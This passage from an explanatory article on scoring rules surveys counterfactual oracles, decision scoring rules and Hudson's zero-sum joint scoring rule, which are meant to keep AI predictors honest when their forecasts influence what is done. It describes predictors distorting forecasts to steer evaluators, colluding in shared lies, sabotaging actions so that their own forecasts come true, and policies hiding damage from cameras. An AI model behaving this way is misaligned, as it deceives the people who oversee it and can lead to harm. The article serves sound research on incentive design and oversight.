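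Chen and colleagues prove that a predictor can have a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action, including the disastrous ones, has some chance of being chosen. A warehouse robot that makes 2,000 picks a day could use a worse grip for 20 of them without much harm. A robot that lifts patients would occasionally have to carry out a lift that the evaluator expects to end in a fall. Excluding dangerous lifts doesn't fully solve this, because someone has to decide which lifts are dangerous. If that person relies on the predictor, the predictor can get a good lift excluded by forecasting a fall.

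Making the chance of trying an action tiny causes other problems. If the chance is one in a million, the score is multiplied by a million when the robot does try the action. Chen and colleagues show that as the chance shrinks, the most a decision maker might have to pay the experts grows without limit. Hudson points out that when the predictor is a trained model, tiny chances also require enormous amounts of training data, since the robot would need a million attempts on average to try a one-in-a-million action once.

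The evaluator must also keep to the stated probabilities. Suppose an operator agrees to use the rejected grip 1% of the time but backs out on nine of every ten occasions when it is due. The rejected grip then counts for only a tenth of what it should. An honest predictor scores −0.76 and one that understates A scores −0.66, so the false forecast again does better. Chen and colleagues admit that managers would not credibly commit to occasionally hiring the slower developer, and a nurse would presumably be even less willing to drop a patient.

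### Hiding some of the forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring a predictor only when nobody has seen its forecast. They call the design a *counterfactual oracle*, an oracle being an AI system that only answers questions. In a small random share of cases, the system hides the forecast, waits for the real outcome and scores the forecast automatically. In all other cases, people see the forecast and the predictor gets nothing. The reward is

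$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where I_E is 1 if the system hides the forecast and 0 if it doesn't, F is the outcome, o is the forecast, and S is a proper score. The predictor therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the fragile load, this is the 90% warning that brings the helper.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. The error stayed above zero when people saw the forecasts, because profits then came out about 30% higher than predicted.

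Hiding forecasts still leaves the problem of choosing between actions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Likewise, a robot would sometimes have to use grip B without anyone seeing the forecast for it, which amounts to choosing at random again. Staff would also get no warning if the hidden forecast was that a patient would fall.

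The design can also fail with two predictors if the system hides their forecasts at different times. If the system hides only the first forecast, the helper may still respond to the second. The first predictor would then score best by forecasting a 10% chance of breakage, because the helper usually assists with the load. To prevent this, the system has to hide both forecasts at once.

#### Keeping the consequences out of training

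*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version that hides warnings only in the model the system uses for planning. People then always receive the real warnings, but there are no longer real cases without a warning to check the model's predictions of what people would do in them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises a related concern that the safety of such a predictor depends on exactly which hypothetical case it considers and how it represents that case internally.

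*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) relies on careful credit assignment. The predictor may model how people will react to its forecasts, but developers do not use the consequences of those forecasts in the same training run or to choose between predictors. A separate part of the system searches for forecasts that remain correct after people react, and selects a safer one if there are several. If there are none, it can select a forecast that remains nearly correct.

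The closest forecast can still be unsafe. For the fragile load, a forecast of 70% comes closest, missing the true chance by 20 points, but it also keeps the helper away. The design's separate safety guardrail would have to catch cases like this. In *Rollback*, developers corrected a world model as they went, using the results of actions it had helped to choose. The restriction on training, applied strictly, would also prevent this.

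Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the predictor to a short list of answers, so it has little room to manipulate anyone through what it writes. That wouldn't help with the grips, because answering "B" is enough to steer the robot.

### Paying for good results

A decision maker can also ask an expert to recommend an action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, considers both this approach and asking for predictions about every action. An expert who is asked for a recommendation needs a reason to recommend the best action. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that the decision maker can provide that reason by giving or selling the expert shares in the result.

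Suppose a share pays 1 point if the grip succeeds and nothing if it fails. The first sliver of a share is free and the price rises steadily, so that a quantity m costs m²/2 in total. The expert's score is

$$S = m\,y - \frac{m^2}{2}$$

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the expert recommends grip A, the best purchase is 0.5 shares, for an expected profit of 0.125 points. For grip B, it is 0.25 shares and a profit of only 0.031. The expert therefore recommends A, and the purchase reveals that A has a 50% chance of success.

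Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the evaluator cannot strictly reward the expert for any other detail of the outcome without weakening the incentive to recommend the best action. For the robot that tidies toys, for example, any reward for detail would favour leaving the toys on the floor, because that result is certain.

The combined score from Boeken and colleagues avoids this problem because they assume a known minimum gap in value between any two actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow the gap to be arbitrarily small, so even a small reward for accuracy could change the recommendation.

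An expected value is a poor substitute for a forecast when people are giving feedback. An evaluator could learn from it that grip A succeeds half the time, but not whether a failure means the glass slips back onto the table or shatters in someone's hand. Payment by result, like the combined score, requires someone to put a number on each outcome.

Hudson also warns that rewarding a predictor by the result can fail when the outcome affects the evaluator's ability to report its value. A predictor rewarded according to the evaluator's rating gains from recommending actions that hide damage, which is the same problem as the robot that turns a camera away. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, none should be able to bet against the project, because an expert who did would gain from a bad recommendation.

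Developers could use two predictors, rewarding one for the results of the action it recommends and scoring the other on its forecast of that action. If the second predictor makes its forecast after the evaluator has chosen the action, the forecast cannot influence that choice. The evaluator then gets a detailed forecast of one action, but no forecasts of other actions to compare it with.

### Making two predictors compete

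Hudson's remedy, the *joint scoring rule*, lets the evaluator see forecasts for every action without having to put a number on each outcome. It asks at least two predictors for forecasts and scores each one relative to the others:

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a)$$

Here n is the number of predictors, p_{i,a} is predictor i's forecast for the chosen action a, q_a is the true probability distribution of its outcomes, and s is an ordinary, symmetric proper score. With two predictors, each gets its own score minus the other's. These differences add up to zero, so the rule is *zero-sum*.

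If the robot switches to a more predictable grip, both honest predictors' scores improve by the same amount. The difference between them stays zero, so the predictors gain nothing by steering the robot toward that grip.

The evaluator also needs a rule for when the two predictors disagree. Under Hudson's *optimistic-max* rule, the evaluator takes the more favourable forecast for each action, then chooses the action that looks best. In the table, the true success rates are still 50% for A and 25% for B, and both predictors know them.

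| First predictor (A, B) | Second predictor (A, B) | Grip used | First predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | A | −0.22 |
| 50%, 51% | 50%, 25% | B | −0.14 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | B | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | B | 0 |

In the first row, the first predictor understates A, as a lone predictor would. The evaluator uses the honest rival's 50% forecast, so the robot still uses A, and the false forecast scores −0.916 against the rival's −0.693. Overstating B changes which grip the robot uses, but the first predictor also loses points because the robot then tests the false forecast.

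When both predictors give the same false forecasts, as in the last two rows, neither loses anything, but either could gain by being honest. If both understate A, one of them can report 50%, which switches the robot to A and earns that predictor 0.22 points. If both overstate B, one can report the true figure of 25%. The robot still uses B because of the other forecast, and the honest predictor gains 0.25 points.

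This is the idea behind Hudson's Theorem 2. An *equilibrium* is a set of forecasts from which no predictor can gain by changing its own. An honest predictor never expects a score below zero, and the scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium every predictor expects zero. Any false forecast that changes the choice, or that concerns the chosen action, would let some predictor score above zero, so it cannot be part of an equilibrium. The evaluator therefore gets the best action and an honest forecast for it.

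By Theorem 6, a symmetric scoring rule can give this guarantee only if it is zero-sum. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build the competition in deliberately. The theorem doesn't rule out payment by result, which isn't symmetric because it treats success and failure differently.

Hudson's conference version also considers a type of patient with a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A single predictor scores best by forecasting 90% without the care and falsely forecasting something higher with it, so that doctors withhold the care and the outcome is easier to predict. With an honest rival, the doctors would see the rival's 20% forecast and provide the care. A false forecast of 91% would then score about −1.44.

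#### When optimism is dangerous

Acting on the more favourable forecast is a strange rule for irreversible actions. If one predictor gives a lift a 0.1% chance of injuring the patient and the other gives it 10%, the evaluator accepts the 0.1% forecast under this rule. Most nurses would reasonably stop and find out why the forecasts differ.

The rule also makes accidental errors more likely to matter. When eight actions would all fail, a simulator with DreamTrue's error rate has about a 50% chance of showing at least one as a success. Adding a second simulator with the same error rate and independent mistakes raises the chance that at least one of the simulators shows a success to about 74%.

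Hudson shows that two predictors also work if the evaluator averages their forecasts, provided the evaluator's preferences meet a standard consistency condition. Averaging uses both forecasts, so it is the more practical rule when predictors make mistakes. With three or more predictors, averaging can fail because one honest predictor may not outweigh several that understate the best action.

### Honest forecasts for the actions the robot doesn't take

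Theorem 2 is enough for choosing an action but not for training a policy. A predictor can't gain from a false forecast about an untaken action, but it may not be penalized for one. In the grip example, both predictors could report anything from about 8% to 50% for grip B and remain in equilibrium. If they reported less than 8%, one could gain by overstating B, because the robot would then use grip B and expose the other's error. Under the squared penalty, even forecasts of 0% could remain in equilibrium. Hudson therefore considers the basic rule insufficient for evaluating a policy's candidate actions.

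One decision rule always chooses an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. In theory, this makes them honest about everything (Theorem 5). In practice, even a tiny error would count as a disagreement, so the robot could take a terrible action.

Theorem 12 offers a safer compromise. The evaluator chooses at random, but only among actions they would accept if they knew the true probabilities. The choice must also meet three conditions:

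- If a predictor makes some of its forecasts more favourable, the evaluator must not rule out all of those actions as a result.
- If a predictor makes its forecast for one action less favourable, the evaluator must not rule out a different action as a result.
- If the evaluator would rule out an action either way, a change in its forecast must not affect the chances of the other actions.

With a zero-sum score and optimistic treatment of disagreements, the evaluator chooses each action with the same probability as they would with full knowledge. Every action that might be chosen gets an honest forecast, and unacceptable actions are never chosen.

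Suppose a policy proposes eight ways to lift a vase, and the evaluator would accept five. Of the 28 possible comparisons, 10 are between two acceptable lifts, and both forecasts are honest. Another 15 are between an acceptable lift and an unacceptable one, so the evaluator can at least tell which is better. The other three are between two unacceptable lifts, which the forecasts may rank wrongly, so developers should leave those comparisons out of the training data.

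Unlike the method from Chen and colleagues, this one doesn't divide the score by the action's probability, so the evaluator doesn't have to know that probability exactly. But the incentive to give accurate forecasts for rare actions is then weak. A false forecast of 5% for grip B loses 0.22 points when the robot uses B, but only about 0.002 on average if the robot uses B 1% of the time.

Taking second-best actions still lowers the success rate. A robot that uses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time succeeds in 47.5% of attempts, compared with 50% if it always uses A. When the object is a family heirloom, the evaluator may accept only the best lift. The guarantee then covers only that lift, and the forecasts needed for comparison again go unchecked.

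### What happened in the toy experiments

Hudson tested the rule in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated evaluator with randomly generated preferences usually chose the actions that looked best, but gave every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson deliberately let training reward the predictor for its effect on the evaluator's choice.

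Without the joint rule, the predictor became very accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The evaluator's utility stopped improving when this accuracy fell. With the joint rule, both kinds of accuracy improved and the evaluator's utility kept rising. The differences were statistically significant.

The distortion reinforced itself. As the forecast for an action got worse, training pushed the predictor harder to keep the evaluator away from that action. Training also discouraged corrections that would have made the evaluator more likely to choose it.

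Hudson used two versions of the rule. In the first, the predictor competed against an identical copy of itself. In the second, random changes inside the network (*dropout*) produced two slightly different forecasts. Let D_a be the chance that the evaluator chooses action a, and write s(p_a) for the expected score of one predictor's forecast and s(p̄_a) for its rival's. Training adjusts the predictor in the direction

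$$\sum_a D_a'\,\big[s(p_a) - s(\bar p_a)\big] \;+\; \sum_a D_a\, s'(p_a)$$

where a prime marks the effect of a small change in the forecasts. The first sum rewards changing the evaluator's choice, and the second rewards accuracy. With identical copies, the bracket is zero, so only the reward for accuracy is left.

A second experiment began with predictors that had already learned to distort their forecasts. Making a predictor compete against an identical copy reduced the distortion about as much as removing the reward for influence, as the formula suggests. The dropout version worked faster and ended with more accurate forecasts and higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over removing the reward for influence, but not over using identical copies. Hudson suspects that dropout helps because the more accurate copy gains when the evaluator chooses an action that the other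 copy has misjudged.

So developers who train a predictor by gradient descent can get much of the benefit without competition. The case for the joint rule is stronger if the predictor itself searches for high-scoring forecasts, or if developers select predictors by their live results.

The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the squared penalty, or restricted the evaluator to actions of above-median value. The last variation is closest to Theorem 12 because the evaluator never tried the worst actions. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the experiments independently or tried the rule with a video world model and human evaluators.

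### Where the guarantee can fail

The proofs assume that all the predictors have correct estimates of the probabilities. Suppose the second predictor mistakenly estimates grip B's chance of success at 2%, while the first correctly estimates it at 25%. If the first predictor reports 51% for B, the robot uses B, even though it is the worse grip, and the first predictor gains 0.29 points because the second predictor's forecast was even less accurate.

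Manifund's *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, a page about Hudson's project, reports that the experimental results held when the predictors had different information. However, the project did not extend the theory to this case, which was the only planned result it did not achieve. Using copies of one model as the predictors makes their beliefs more alike, but copies also share mistakes. If both wrongly predict that a shallow grasp will usually work, neither loses points for it.

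Collusion is another possible weakness. Two predictors cannot both gain points by colluding, because their scores add up to zero, but the table of grips shows that they can both lie without losing any. If they had another reason to prefer grip B, such as a company's profit from selling the gripper, their only incentive to tell the truth would be the 0.22 points one of them could gain by doing so. Predictors that meet repeatedly might learn to forgo those points.

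The actions also need to be specified in enough detail that the predictor can't influence how the operator carries them out, so there may be many of them. Hudson proves that the evaluator can search them efficiently by repeatedly halving the set. The predictors forecast what would happen if the search continued in each half, and the evaluator picks one. Ten such choices reduce 1,024 combinations of grip, speed and angle to a single action. A video world model can simulate a particular movement, but it would also need to predict which movement the evaluator would finally choose.

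Finally, the predictor must have no influence except through its forecast. A model that both predicts the result and controls the gripper could forecast a 99% chance of failure for a grip that works half the time, then loosen the fingers to make the grip fail. Its logarithmic score would be −0.01, compared with −0.69 for an honest 50% forecast. Developers therefore need to keep the predictor separate from the policy.

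### An honest forecast can still mislead

Even an honest predictor gives the evaluator probabilities, which people may find much harder to judge than a video. If it generated clips that matched those probabilities, grip A would succeed in half of its clips and grip B in a quarter. An evaluator who compared one clip of each would see only A succeed in 37.5% of cases, only B succeed in 12.5%, and the same result for both in the rest. With ten clips of each, A would succeed more often than B in about 83% of comparisons, but the evaluator would have to watch 20 clips to compare two actions.

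Rare harm is harder to show. If a lift has a 1% chance of injuring the patient, there is about a 90% chance that ten randomly sampled clips will show no injury. Developers could state the probability beside the clips, or always include the worst plausible result. Showing an injury in one clip out of ten would help people notice the risk, but they might conclude that injuries happen 10% of the time.

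A forecast can also correctly show what the camera will record and still omit something the evaluator needs to know. If a robot is about to sweep broken glass under a rug, an accurate video shows a clean floor. If the evaluator approves it, the policy will learn to hide the glass. Better incentives for the predictor cannot fix this, because the video is already correct.

Further questions would help, such as whether there will be glass under the rug or a crack in the cup. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that developers can combine several questions by adding up their scores. Someone still has to lift the rug afterwards, because a scoring rule can reward honesty only about outcomes that somebody checks.
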